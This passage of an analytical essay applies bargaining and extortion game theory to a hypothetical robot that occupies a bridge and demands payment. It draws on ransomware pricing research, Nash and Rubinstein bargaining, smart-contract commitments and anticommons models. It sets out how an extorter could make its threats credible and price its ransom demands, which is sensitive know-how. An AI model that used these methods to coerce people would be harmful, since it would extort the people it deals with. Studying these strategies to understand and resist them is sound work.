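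Ryan and colleagues adapt the device to ransomware. Their attacker abandons the negotiation with probability 1 − (C/R)^a, where C is the victim's offer, R is the ransom demanded and a is any positive number. If the victim offers nothing, the attacker is now certain to abandon the negotiation. They argue that a kidnapper might be reluctant to kill even if the family ignored him, but a ransomware attacker has no such reluctance about leaving files locked.

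Under this rule, the best demand in the bridge example is again 30a/(1 + a), but a can now be 1 or more. That demand is 15 at a = 1 and 27 at a = 9, which is close to the full ceiling.

A very high a can backfire. Ryan and colleagues point out that an attacker rarely knows exactly what the files are worth, and that an aggressive one loses ransoms by punishing low offers. Suppose the occupier demands 27 with a = 9, but this user knows a shortcut and would lose only 20 from a blocked bridge. The user's best offer is 18, and the occupier accepts it with a probability of less than 3%. If an occupier with a = 1 demanded 15, the same user would offer 10, and the occupier would accept with a probability of two thirds.

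Selten's model shows how a user should respond to an occupier with a temper, but it doesn't explain the temper. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that a kidnapper may lose his temper when he believes the family could pay and has chosen not to. Ryan and colleagues give a more calculated reason for refusing low offers: an attacker who accepts them will receive only low offers. This reason again depends on reputation, so it wouldn't help an occupier that makes one demand and never meets another user. A designer could program a robot to stay after a low offer, but the program would influence the user only if the user knew about it.

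Iqbal and colleagues also change Selten's assumption that the police are equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether he kills the hostage or releases him. Releasing the hostage remains the kidnapper's best rational choice if the police are more likely to catch him after a killing, but it may not be if they are more likely to catch him after a release. The same could happen on the bridge if a payment left a trail to the occupier and a blockade didn't.

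### Three ratios for judging a threat

*Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, an essay by Tobias Baumann, offers a rougher test. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. By pressing a button, Alice can wipe out everything Bob owns, though doing so costs her $500. She tells him that she will press it unless he pays her $1,000. Baumann calculates three ratios:

- r1 divides what the threatener gains if the victim pays by what it loses if it carries out the threat. For Alice this is 1,000/500 = 2.
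- r2 divides the cost of paying by the extra loss the victim suffers if it refuses and the threatener acts. For Bob this is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11.
- t divides the harm to the victim by the cost to the threatener, which gives 10,000/500 = 20.

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1. If the button cost Alice $5,000, for example, r1 would be only 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, r2 would be 9, and Bob would have little to lose by refusing. If the button also destroyed all her own money, t would be 1 and he would have good reason to doubt her.

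The second ratio, r2, determines how likely the threat must seem before paying is worthwhile. Bob should pay $1,000 if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button, because his expected loss from refusing is then larger than $1,000. An r2 of 1 corresponds to a 50% chance. On the bridge, a demand for 20 gives an r2 of 20/10 = 2, and the user should pay only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the occupier will stay. A demand for 10 lowers r2 to 0.5 and the required chance to a third.

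Once the robot is on the bridge, staying costs it 6, so r1 is above 1 for any demand above 6. Since r2 is below 1 for any demand below 15 and t is 30/6 = 5, demands between 6 and 15 pass the test. Before the robot seizes the bridge, it stands to gain the payment minus 5 and to lose 11, so r1 is above 1 only for demands above 16, and no demand passes. Alice's example avoids this complication because making the threat costs her nothing.

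A threat can pass the test without being credible. Alice passes comfortably, but by backward induction she wouldn't spend $500 to press the button after Bob had refused. Baumann lists how credibility relates to these payoffs as an open question. The ratios are more useful for comparing situations in which the threatener has some chance of following through.

A companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, adds a counterthreat. Bob gets a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, carrying out her threat effectively costs her $2,500 and does $11,000 of damage. Her r1 falls from 2 to 0.4, and t falls from 20 to 4.4. But pressing his button would cost Bob money too, so Alice has the same reason to doubt his threat as he has to doubt hers.

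### Extortion by promising a reward

With a binding commitment, an extorter doesn't need to be angry or have any use for the resource. Ramírez and colleagues calculate how much it can extract if its threat is a promise to reward somebody else. They call the fee c1 and the reward c2 (this c1 is not the cost of the detour).

The model starts with an ordinary game with one equilibrium in which the players don't randomise. The extorter publicly commits to a fee, a reward and the move that earns another player the reward. If the victim accepts, the players play the Accept game, which is the original game with the fee subtracted from all the victim's payoffs. The fee is the same whatever anyone does next, so it doesn't change how they play. If the victim declines, the players play the Decline game, in which the other player receives the reward whenever it makes the named move.

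One of their examples is a game called Concord, in which both players do best by cooperating. The row player chooses Top or Bottom and the column player chooses Left or Right. An outsider demands a fee of 2 from the row player and promises the column player 3 for choosing Left if the row player declines to pay. Each pair below lists the row player's payoff first.

| Moves | Original game | Accept game | Decline game |
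|---|---|---|---|
| Top, Left | 4, 4 | 2, 4 | 4, 7 |
| Top, Right | 8, 6 | 6, 6 | 8, 6 |
| Bottom, Left | 6, 8 | 4, 8 | 6, 11 |
| Bottom, Right | 10, 10 | 8, 10 | 10, 10 |

In the original game, the players choose Bottom and Right and get 10 each. They make the same choices in the Accept game, which leaves the row player with 8. In the Decline game, the column player switches to Left, which gives it 11 instead of 10. The row player still does best with Bottom but now gets only 6, so it accepts and pays the fee.

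The scheme succeeds under three conditions:

- The reward must be large enough that the column player wants to keep choosing Left in the new equilibrium.
- It must also be large enough to draw the column player away from the old equilibrium, so that the Decline game has only one equilibrium.
- After paying the fee, the victim must be better off than it would be in the Decline game.

In Concord, choosing Left lowers the column player's payoff by 2 whatever the row player does, so the reward must be above 2. The row player loses 10 − 6 = 4 when the column player switches, so the fee must be below 4.

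Ramírez and colleagues find that 56.25% of all games with two players and two moves each are vulnerable to this scheme. In these games, at least one player gets its best possible outcome in equilibrium, and so has something to lose. Games like Concord are the most vulnerable because the extorter can target either player.

The victim and the recipient of the reward can be the same player. Suppose the column player in Concord gets 6 for Top and Left and 4 for Top and Right, and the other payoffs stay the same. The extorter tells the row player that unless it pays 2, it will be given 3 whenever it chooses Top. With the reward, Top is always better for the row player than Bottom. The column player anticipates this and chooses Left, so the row player ends up with 4 + 3 = 7. It would have 8 after paying the fee, so it pays to prevent the reward. This version of the threat works in about 17% of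 such games.

Parking for three periods costs the third robot, which parks on the bridge if the user declines, 11, so a reward of 12 is enough to persuade it. The user would pay a fee of up to 30 to avoid the detour. If the user pays, nobody parks on the bridge and the extorter spends nothing, because it owes the reward only after a refusal. If users pay a demand of 30 half the time, the extorter would expect to make 15 − 6 = 9 per attempt, compared with 4 for the occupier that has to park before it can ask.

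Ramírez and colleagues leave counteroffers for later work, but they seem to matter. With a reward of 12, the third robot gains only 1 by parking. The user could decline the extorter's demand and promise the robot slightly more than 1 to stay away, if that promise is binding too. To charge 30, the extorter would have to promise a reward of at least 41, so that the user would have to pay at least 30 to outbid it. A larger promise costs the extorter nothing if the user accepts the demand, but the extorter loses 41 if the user declines.

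### Smart contracts and the first commitment

Ramírez and colleagues suggest that smart contracts could make the promise of a reward binding. These are programs that carry out set conditions automatically on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. Because the ledger is public, the victim can read the contract and check the threat. It would also let software agents search for profitable targets and submit threats automatically. The paper presents this as a vulnerability and reports no actual cases.

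A contract could also make the original occupier's threat to stay credible. Before demanding money, the robot deposits 10, which it loses if it leaves the bridge within three periods without a payment. After a refusal, leaving now gives it −5 − 10 = −15, while staying gives it −11 because it gets the deposit back. It stays, so the user should pay 20. Any deposit above 6 would work, and the occupier gets it back if the user pays. The contract could also hold the user's payment until the bridge is clear, which makes the promise to leave credible. Since the contract would be a program on a ledger, it would need a reliable outside report of where the robot is.

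The user can use the same tool by depositing, say, 35 in a contract that keeps the money if the user ever pays an occupier. Even a payment of 1 would then cost the user 36, more than the 30 it would lose by taking the detour. An occupier that reads the contract before setting out has nothing to gain and stays away, so the user crosses at its usual cost of 10 and keeps its deposit.

The outcome depends on who binds itself first. If the occupier is already on the bridge and has made its deposit, the user does better to pay 20, which leaves it with 70, than to bind itself to refuse, which leaves it with 60. If both bind themselves without seeing what the other has done, the user takes the detour and the occupier loses 11.

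*Factors of extortion scenarios* considers agents that can read each other's source code and predict each other perfectly. The occupier could foresee a refusal and not come, but it's just as plausible that it verifiably commits to staying and the user, foreseeing that, pays. The essay finds no obvious solution. It also mentions an argument that when only one agent can predict the other, that agent is at a disadvantage. For example, if the user can read the occupier's contract but the occupier can't read the user's, the occupier may bind itself to stay regardless, which gives the user a reason to pay.

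The answer may depend on how the agents make decisions. An agent that follows causal decision theory chooses each action for the effects it will cause. The essay suggests that such an occupier might be unable to commit to carrying out a threat, in which case users could ignore the threat unless something external, such as the deposit, bound the occupier to it. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what situation it was in. An updateless user might disregard even good evidence that the occupier will stay, if a policy of doing so would have kept occupiers away.

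## What payment will the two agents agree on?

Once the user believes that the occupier will stay, both agents prefer any price between 0 and 30 to no deal. The occupier can't recover what it spent on reaching the bridge, so it would rather leave with 1 than with nothing, and the user would rather pay 29 than take the detour. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989) that economists long attributed the outcome of such talks to the vague notion of "bargaining ability". The mathematician John Nash instead asked what two fully rational agents of equal skill would agree on.

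For simplicity, suppose the occupier has prepaid its stay with a parking permit, so it has spent 11 whether or not the user pays it to leave.

### Dividing the gain

Nash's solution starts from each agent's disagreement payoff, which is what it gets if the two fail to agree. If u1 and u2 are the agents' payoffs from a deal and d1 and d2 are their disagreement payoffs, the solution is the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

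(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2)

The user gets 90 − p if it pays p and 60 if it takes the detour, so it gains 30 − p from a deal. The occupier gains p. The product of the two gains, p(30 − p), peaks at 225 when the price is 15, compared with 200 when the price is 10 or 20. The agents therefore agree on 15, which splits the gain of 30 equally and leaves the occupier with a profit of 4.

Multiplying the two gains may look arbitrary, but Nash (1950), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, describes two ways of arriving at a solution. One is to list properties that any reasonable solution should have and show that only one solution has them all. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, names four:

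- Efficiency: no other deal would be better for both agents.
- Symmetry: agents in identical positions gain the same amount.
- Invariance: measuring an agent's payoff in different units doesn't change the deal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: ruling out deals that the agents wouldn't have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

In the bridge example, the first two are enough to give a price of 15, because the occupier receives every unit the user pays. The other two matter when the agents value money differently. Suppose the occupier is cautious and values a payment of p at √p, so that it values a sure 4 the same as an even chance of 16 or nothing. The product √p(30 − p) is largest at a price of 10. The cautious occupier accepts 10 rather than 15 because it is less willing to risk getting nothing.

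The other way is to model the talks themselves. In Nash's demand game, both agents state their demands at the same time. They get what they asked for if the demands are compatible, and their disagreement payoffs if not. This game has many equilibria. For example, the occupier could demand 25 and the user 5, or each could demand 15. Nash therefore made the agents slightly unsure how much there was to divide, so that each had to weigh the gain from a larger demand against the greater risk of losing the deal. As this uncertainty shrinks, the equilibrium in which they may reach a deal approaches his solution.

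### Offers and counteroffers

Ariel Rubinstein's model of 1982 has the agents take turns. The occupier names a price, and the user either accepts it or waits one round and names its own price, with no limit on the number of rounds. Each agent has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its value that a gain keeps if it arrives one round later. A patient agent has a δ close to 1. The model has only one subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the agent that makes the first offer gets this share of the gain:

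(1 − δ2) / (1 − δ1δ2)

Here δ1 belongs to the agent that makes the first offer and δ2 to the other.

Suppose the occupier goes first with a δ of 0.95, and the user is less patient, with a δ of 0.8. The occupier's share is 0.2/0.24, or five sixths, so it demands 25 and leaves the user a gain of 5. If the user refused, it could offer 23.75 in the next round, which is worth as much to the occupier as waiting another round for 25. The user would then keep 6.25, but the delay would reduce the value of that gain to 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, so the user gains nothing by waiting and pays 25 at once.

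When both agents have a δ of 0.9, the price is 15.8 if the occupier goes first and 14.2 if the user does. As the rounds get shorter, this first-mover advantage disappears and the price approaches 15. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) prove more generally that the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to agree becomes negligible, whether that pressure comes from the agents' impatience or from the risk that talks will break down.

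Hernandez-Castro and colleagues apply Rubinstein's formula to ransomware and conclude that victims can't gain much by bargaining. A gang with many attacks under way hardly minds waiting a month for one payment, so its discount factor δ is close to 1 and the ransom is close to the most the victim would pay.

A robot that pays to stand on a bridge is in a weaker bargaining position. If each agent loses a fixed amount per round of delay, rather than a fraction of its gain, the agent that loses less gets nearly everything. Suppose the occupier has no permit and loses 2 per round, while the user loses 1. The occupier can then demand at most 1 in its opening offer, because the user could refuse, wait one round at a loss of 1, and get the bridge for nothing. If the user loses 3 per round instead, the occupier gets the whole 30.

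### Is the detour a fallback or an exit?

The price of 15 assumes that the user takes the detour if talks fail. This assumption is right if something outside the agents' control may end the talks, such as a dispatcher who could send the user on the detour at any moment.

Usually, though, the user decides when to leave. While it waits at the bridge, it delivers nothing and the occupier earns nothing, so both disagreement payoffs are 0. A deal is now worth 90 to the two together, and an even split would give each 45. But the user can get 60 by driving off, so it would never accept 45. The price must let the user keep 60, so it is 30, the most the user would pay.

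The user might threaten to leave unless the occupier accepts 15 instead of 30. But leaving would give the user 60, the same as it gets by paying 30, so the occupier can ignore the threat. Economists call such an alternative an outside option. According to Binmore and colleagues, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than its holder would get from bargaining without it. In that case, the holder gets exactly the value of the option and the other agent gets the rest.

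The table shows both prices for detours of different lengths, with the delivery worth 100 and the crossing costing 10 as usual.

| Cost of the detour | User's payoff from the detour | Price if failed talks lead to the detour | Price if the user may leave for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 5 | 10 |
| 40 | 60 | 15 | 30 |
| 55 | 45 | 22.5 | 45 |
| 70 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| 90 | 10 | 40 | 45 |

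In the last column, the price stops rising once the detour costs more than 55, because the user would then do better with an even split than by leaving. Above that point, the value of the delivery can affect the price even though it doesn't affect the ceiling. With a detour that costs 70, increasing the delivery's value from 100 to 200 raises the price from 45 to 60, while the ceiling stays at 60.

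In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this theory on people, comparing it with the conventional practice of treating an outside option as a disagreement payoff. They found that the theory's prediction performed well.

An alternative that the user can use while the talks continue counts as a disagreement payoff. Suppose the occupier has seized a server that the user needs every day, and the user can run its jobs on a slower one at an extra cost of 30 per day. If the user does so throughout the dispute, the agents have only that 30 to divide, and the price is 15 per day. If the user leaves the jobs idle and only says it could switch, the price can be as high as 30. The user should therefore start using its alternative before bargaining.

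These results depend on when an agent can leave the talks. In the model above, an agent can leave only after hearing and refusing an offer. The 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues reports that the economist Avner Shaked changed this rule so that an agent could leave right after the other refused its offer, as when somebody hangs up the phone. The changed model has several equilibria, and in some of them a threat to leave is credible. A user that can drive off as soon as the occupier turns down 15 might therefore get the bridge for 15 after all.

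The occupier may have an outside option too, if a second user wants the resource. Suppose it holds one booking slot for which one user would pay up to 30 and another up to 20. If the occupier announces its price to both and both can reply with offers, the first user gets the slot for about 20. If the second user would pay only 10, the price is about 15, the same as with no second user. If the occupier has to phone the users one at a time, the price is about 15 in both cases.

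### Threats chosen to move the price

In the examples so far, the agents take their disagreement payoffs as given. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, lets them choose. Each agent first commits itself to what it will do if the talks fail, and these threats determine the disagreement payoffs. The agents then bargain as before. When they can pay each other in money, Nash's solution gives the occupier half of the total gain plus half the difference between the disagreement payoffs. On the bridge, where a deal is worth 90 in total, the price is:

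p = (90 + occupier's disagreement payoff − user's disagreement payoff) / 2

So a threat that costs the occupier money still raises the price if it costs the user more. Suppose the occupier has no permit, so that staying costs it 6. For another 10 it could also block the long road, which would cost the user another 20. The user, for its part, could report the occupier, at a cost of 5 to itself and 15 to the occupier. Leaving out the 5 that the occupier has already spent on reaching the bridge, the possible threats have these results:

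| What happens if talks fail | Occupier's payoff | User's payoff | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The occupier leaves | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| The occupier stays | −6 | 60 | 12 |
| The occupier stays and blocks the long road | −16 | 40 | 17 |
| The occupier stays and the user reports it | −21 | 55 | 7 |
| The occupier does both and the user reports it | −31 | 35 | 12 |

Each agent does better with its harsher threat, whatever the other chooses, so they end up in the last row. The price there is 12, the same as if neither had gone beyond the simple blockade. They agree on this price and carry out neither threat, but if the talks failed, their combined payoff would be 4 instead of 90.

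The result holds only if both agents have committed to their threats in advance, since neither would want to carry out its threat once talks had failed. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) applies similar reasoning to two agents who play a game repeatedly and can sign contracts, and finds that enforcing the threats is much less of a problem in that setting.

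### When the occupier can't see the ceiling

Now suppose the occupier makes a single demand, knowing only that the user's ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60. The user accepts a demand of p if its ceiling is at least p, which has a probability of 1 − p/60. The occupier's expected payment is therefore p(1 − p/60).

| Demand | Users who pay | Expected takings | Expected profit |
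|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 75% | 11.25 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 67% | 13.3 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 50% | 15 | 4 |
| 40 | 33% | 13.3 | 2.3 |

The best demand is 30. Half of the users refuse it, and the occupier takes in 15 on average against its cost of 11.

Whenever a user refuses to pay, the two agents miss a deal that would have benefited both. A user with a ceiling of 20 would have paid 10, and the occupier would have accepted it. But the occupier can't tell this user from one with a ceiling of 50, so to charge the first one 10 it would have to charge both 10. On average, a user stands to lose 30 when the bridge is blocked. Of that 30, the occupier collects 15, the users who pay save 7.5, and the users who refuse lose 7.5 by taking the long road.

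The occupier could lower its demand after a refusal, but users who expect a discount will wait for it. Suppose the occupier can make two demands, and both agents value a gain in the second round at 90% of the same gain now. The occupier then does best by demanding about 28 first and about 25 second. A user with a ceiling of 40 could pay 28 at once and gain 12, but it prefers to wait and gain 15, which is worth 13.5 to it now. Only 15% of users pay the first demand, 42% pay the second, and 42% never pay. The occupier's expected takings are 14, compared with 15 from a single demand, so it would do better if it could commit to making only one.

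The occupier's position gets worse when there are many quick rounds of bargaining. The Coase conjecture holds that a seller who can't commit to a price loses most of its bargaining power, because buyers foresee every reduction. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues therefore argue that a ransomware gang should not offer discounts. A single discount would do no harm if the gang had only one victim, but later victims would expect the same.

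A user can also delay its offer to show that it loses little by waiting. In a model by Anat Admati and Motty Perry, described in the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, one agent doesn't know how much the other loses by delay. Suppose 30 is at stake and the occupier loses 2 per period. The occupier thinks the user probably loses 3 per period but may lose only 0.5. A user that loses 3 pays the full 30 at once. A user that loses 0.5 says nothing for ten periods and then offers 0, which the occupier accepts. The occupier is convinced because a user that loses 3 per period would have lost 30 by waiting that long, as much as by paying at once. The model doesn't let the occupier leave during the wait, though a real one might.

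An occupier doesn't necessarily benefit from being able to drive away. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* studies a seller who can break off talks and sell elsewhere. Buyers who place a low value on the good then have less scope to reveal this by delaying. As a result, buyers who value it highly don't always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller is worse off.

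Economists disagree about whether private information explains long delays. Faruk Gul and Hugo Sonnenschein proved that when only one side has private information, delay almost disappears as the time between offers shrinks. They assumed, among other things, that agents don't change their behaviour as long as their beliefs stay the same. The survey questions whether this assumption is reasonable, and suggests that uncertainty about how rational the opponent is may matter at least as much.

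When neither agent knows how much the other values the bridge, even the best-designed talks can miss deals. Suppose the occupier has a private use for the bridge worth anywhere from 0 to 60, and the user's ceiling lies in the same range. A deal would benefit both in half of all cases. A theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite implies that no voluntary procedure can achieve all of these deals while giving both agents a reason to be honest. The best possible procedure produces a deal only if the ceiling exceeds the occupier's value by at least 15, which happens in about 28% of cases. The agents can achieve this by submitting sealed bids and trading at the average if the user's bid is higher. A user with a ceiling of 30 would bid 25, and an occupier that values the bridge at 18 would ask for 27, so they would miss a deal with a combined gain of 12.

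### Prices in ransomware

Researchers have studied this pricing problem most closely for ransomware, where only the victim knows what the locked files are worth. *Ransomware Negotiation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) begins with whether the victim should pay at all. In its model, releasing the files costs an attacker slightly more than deleting them, so an attacker with no reputation to protect deletes them even after being paid. Victims who foresee this don't pay. If victims can reliably check attackers' track records, an attacker does better by releasing the files after payment, and the victim pays any ransom below both the value of its data and the most it can afford.

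If the victim faces a fixed loss and each side knows the other's limit, Zhang and colleagues put the ransom halfway between the attacker's minimum and the victim's maximum, so limits of 10 and 30 give a ransom of 20. But a company's losses usually grow with each day of downtime, so a later deal saves less. The side making an offer can claim the amount that would be lost if the other side refused. Since the two sides take turns making offers, an attacker that is prepared to bargain indefinitely gets about half of the total loss. The paper therefore advises victims to accept any opening demand below half of what they stand to lose.

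When the limits are private, each side wants to hide its own, and the haggling prolongs the downtime. Zhang and colleagues propose that both sides enter their limits into an encrypted calculation that outputs a ransom without revealing either number. Their proof that neither side gains by lying appears to fail for the attacker. Under their rules, whenever the two limits are compatible, the attacker receives half of the victim's stated limit on average and sometimes has to release the files without payment. An attacker with a minimum of 20 would receive only 15 on average from a victim whose limit was 30. It would do better to state a minimum of 40, which excludes every victim that would bring it less than 20 on average.

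*To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) extends Selten's kidnapping model, in which a low counteroffer may provoke the kidnapper, to an attacker that faces two kinds of victim. Suppose some users would lose 60 from a blockade of the bridge and the rest would lose 15. If the occupier's tendency to punish low offers is a = 0.5, it should demand 20 from the first kind and 5 from the second. If it can't tell them apart, it should demand 5 when fewer than a quarter of users have the larger loss, and otherwise 20, even though the second kind will then offer nothing. Cartwright and colleagues add that haggling is a poor way for the attacker to find out which kind of victim it faces.

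In the model by Ryan and colleagues, an attacker that overestimates the value of the data loses more than one that underestimates it by the same amount. At the model's most profitable level of aggression, an estimate 20% too low costs the attacker 20% of its revenue, while an estimate 20% too high costs it 57%. The attacker would profit from spending about a tenth of the data's value on improving the estimate.

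Real gangs differ in how much they negotiate. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues cite a small test in which an employee of the security company F-Secure told four gangs that the ransom was too expensive. One gave no discount, and the others cut their demands by 17%, 30% and 67%. The gang that gave the 17% discount ran Jigsaw, a program that deletes some of the victim's files every hour, so the victim loses more files by waiting.

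*An economic analysis of ransomware and its welfare consequences* (Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Cartwright, 2020) estimates the most profitable ransom from a survey of 149 people at the University of Kent. Respondents said they would pay an average of £103 to recover lost files. They said they would want an average of £719 in compensation for losing them, although the median was only £100. Using the compensation answers, the paper estimates that the most profitable ransom is about £950. Only about 10% of victims would pay this, but it would bring in £99 per victim attacked. At £150, over 40% would pay, but the ransom would bring in only about £60 per victim attacked.

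The £950 figure comes from a smooth curve fitted to the answers, and without the smoothing the most profitable ransom is £1,500. The £950 figure also depends on few people, since only 17 respondents valued their files that highly. The finding that a high ransom with few payers can be the most profitable is more reliable than either number. A high ransom is worse for victims, who would lose about £250 each on average at £950, compared with £140 at £300. If the gang could separate victims with valuable files from the rest and charge each group a different ransom, its revenue would rise by about a third.

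Attackers who target companies may not need to guess how much a victim will pay. Pepijn Hack, an analyst at the security company Fox-IT, studied more than 700 ransomware negotiations from 2019 and 2020 and concluded that the attackers knew before the talks began how much their victims would pay. Ryan and colleagues point out that an attacker inside a company's network can read its accounts and business plans.

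## What changes when several agents each hold a part that one agent needs?

Suppose the road to the customer now crosses two bridges, one after the other, and a different occupier holds each. The user needs both, so paying to free one is useless unless the other opens too. Economists call such parts complementary, like a left shoe and a right shoe. With the interchangeable bridges discussed earlier, the user needed only one.

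A single occupier would have no reason to seize the second bridge, because one blocked bridge already forces the user onto the detour. A rival might seize it to get a share of the payment. The most the user would pay stays the same, but that amount now has to cover both occupiers' demands.

### When the holders set prices independently

As before, suppose the user's ceiling is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 60, so that a single occupier would ask for 30. With two occupiers asking for p1 and p2, the user pays only if its ceiling is at least p1 + p2. The first occupier's expected takings are therefore:

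p1(1 − (p1 + p2)/60)

For any given p2, this is largest when p1 = (60 − p2)/2. The second occupier makes the same calculation, and both conditions hold only if each asks for 20. The total price is then 40, a third of users pay, and the occupiers take in about 13.3 between them.

The calculation works for any number of holders. If the ceiling is uniform between 0 and 1 and there are n holders, each sets its price p at half of what the others leave, so p = (1 − (n − 1)p)/2. This gives a price of 1/(n + 1) each and a total of n/(n + 1), and a deal happens with probability 1/(n + 1). In the running units, the results are:

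| Holders | Each asks | Total price | Users who pay | Holders' joint takings | User's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 50% | 15 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 33% | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 25% | 11.3 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 17% | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 | 10% | 5.4 | 0.3 |

More holders make everybody worse off because each ignores the harm its price does to the others. Suppose two occupiers each ask for 15 and earn 7.5 on average. If one raises its price to 16, its average earnings rise to 7.73, but the other's fall to 7.25 because fewer users pay. The other has the same reason to raise its price. In one equilibrium, both ask for 60 and nobody ever pays, because neither can make a sale by lowering only its own price.

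The user would therefore do better if one gang held both bridges. The occupiers would also gain by colluding, because they could charge 30 in total and take in 7.5 each instead of 6.7.

The cost of occupation limits how many agents occupy parts. If each occupier spends 11, two independent occupiers both lose money, so the second should not occupy a part. But if seizing a part costs only 0.1, as with a booking slot, up to 23 independent holders can each expect to cover their costs. A user that needed all 23 parts would get them about 4% of the time.

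### The anticommons

The legal scholar Michael Heller named this problem the anticommons in 1998, when he was trying to explain why many buildings in Moscow stood empty while kiosks crowded the streets. Anyone who wanted to use a building needed permission from several agents, each of which could refuse. The name comes from the commons, a resource such as a shared pasture that anyone may use and nobody may close.

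*Symmetric Tragedies* (Buchanan and Yoon, 2000) formally models the anticommons. It opens with Adam Smith's remark that shipping on the Danube would be far more useful to Bavaria, Austria and Hungary if one of them owned the whole river down to the sea.

Their example is a car park beside a village, with plenty of free parking a mile away. Suppose a space in the car park is worth 60 when the site is empty and loses 1 in value with each car that parks. A single owner would admit 30 cars and charge each one 30. If one person sells green permits, another sells red ones, and every driver needs both, each seller charges 20, so a driver pays 40 and only 20 cars park. If instead two people can each admit as many paying cars as they like, and neither can exclude the other's, each admits 20, for a total of 40.

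| Who controls the site | Cars | Value of a space | Total takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | 30 | 30 | 900 |
| Two permit sellers | 20 | 40 | 800 |
| Two people with free access | 40 | 20 | 800 |

The site loses the same amount of value whether it has too few cars or too many. Very many permit sellers would leave it empty, while very many people bringing in cars would make it so crowded that drivers might as well park a mile away. Buchanan and Yoon note that the losses match exactly only when the value of a space falls in a straight line as more cars park.

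A single owner is useful here because it keeps out cars that would get in each other's way. But if users rarely meet on the bridge, there is no crowding for an occupier to relieve, so even one occupier causes only waste, and a second causes more.

In *Commons and Anticommons in a simple Renewable Resource Harvest Model*, Brede and Boschetti (2007) put both problems on a single scale of obstruction. They simulate agents that harvest a shared resource and can pay to reduce everybody else's harvest, for example by lobbying for a rule against the others' fishing gear. An obstructor harvests more than an agent that doesn't obstruct, and the price rises as the total catch falls. Strategies that earn more spread through the population.

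In the simplest version of the model, the resource never runs down. If obstruction takes a lot of effort and few agents start out doing it, it dies out and everybody harvests freely. If it takes little effort and is effective, it spreads until the agents have almost completely shut each other out.

A second version has 80 fishermen and a fish stock that can collapse. At one value of the cost of obstruction, the outcome depends on how many fishermen obstruct at the start. With fewer than 20 obstructors, they fish until the stock collapses. With more than 55, they block each other and leave plenty of fish uncaught. In between, obstruction settles at a moderate level that protects the stock. A policymaker can adjust the cost of obstruction to bring this middle state closer to the best total income, but a small random change is then more likely to lead to overfishing.

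Nobody in this model pays an obstructor to stop, so it doesn't cover occupation for payment. But it shows that obstruction can spread without any demand for money, if blocking others takes few resources and improves the obstructor's own position.

### Why every holder wants to be last

Now suppose everybody knows that the user's ceiling is 30, and the user deals with the two occupiers one at a time, paying each in cash. Suppose also that each bargain splits the gain equally, as in Nash's solution when the user takes the detour if talks fail.

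When the user deals with the last occupier, it can't recover what it paid the first. Opening the road is still worth 30 to the user, so it pays the last occupier 15. The user foresees this when it deals with the first occupier, so freeing the first bridge is worth only 15 to it. It pays the first occupier 7.5 and keeps 7.5. This is hold-up, because the first payment is an investment that the last occupier can exploit.

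Each additional occupier halves what the user keeps, while the last occupier still gets 15. With five occupiers, the user would keep less than 1, so if starting the talks cost 1, the user would take the detour instead.

The last occupier gets 7.5 more than the first, so an occupier that loses 2 per period would wait up to three periods to be last. Nobody can cross if both occupiers wait.

Menezes and Pitchford (2000), in *The Hold-Out Problem*, study this incentive among landowners who can delay by staying away from talks with a developer. Each owner chooses the probability of joining the talks. Owners hold out if a single plot is worth no more to the developer than to its owner, or if the whole site is valuable enough. The two bridges meet the first condition, because one open bridge is useless to the user without the other. *A model of seller holdout*, a later paper with two sellers, finds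 that this kind of delay occurs only when the parts are complementary. The more complementary they are, the more likely the delay is and the more value it wastes.

Making offers to both occupiers at once doesn't help the user much if it must pay as soon as one accepts. Suppose the agents make alternating offers as in Rubinstein's model, with a discount factor δ of 0.9. An occupier that refuses while the other accepts becomes the last one, and can expect a payment worth 14.2 to it now. The user therefore has to offer each occupier 14.2, which leaves it with 1.6, compared with 15.8 if there were only one occupier.

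*Bargaining for Assembly* (Sarkar and Gupta, 2022) cites a general result by Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta that a buyer who needs the parts of two or more sellers can keep at most (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the total gain. This share approaches zero as the agents become more patient and δ approaches 1.

With three occupiers, the user can't make acceptable offers to all of them at once. Each would want at least 14.2, which adds up to 42.6, and the user has only 30 to give, so at least one will refuse and wait. Unlike in the earlier examples of delay, agreement is delayed here even though everybody knows all the numbers.

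Cai (2000), in *Delay in Multilateral Bargaining under Complete information*, analyses this problem for one agent that bargains with each of the others in turn and pays in cash. If the agents are patient enough, long delays are possible, and their length grows quickly with the number of agents. When there are many agents, there are equilibria in which they never agree. In a second model, *Inefficient Markov perfect equilibria in multilateral bargaining*, the central agent can move back and forth between the others and play them off against each other. Wasteful delays are still possible, and the longest grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

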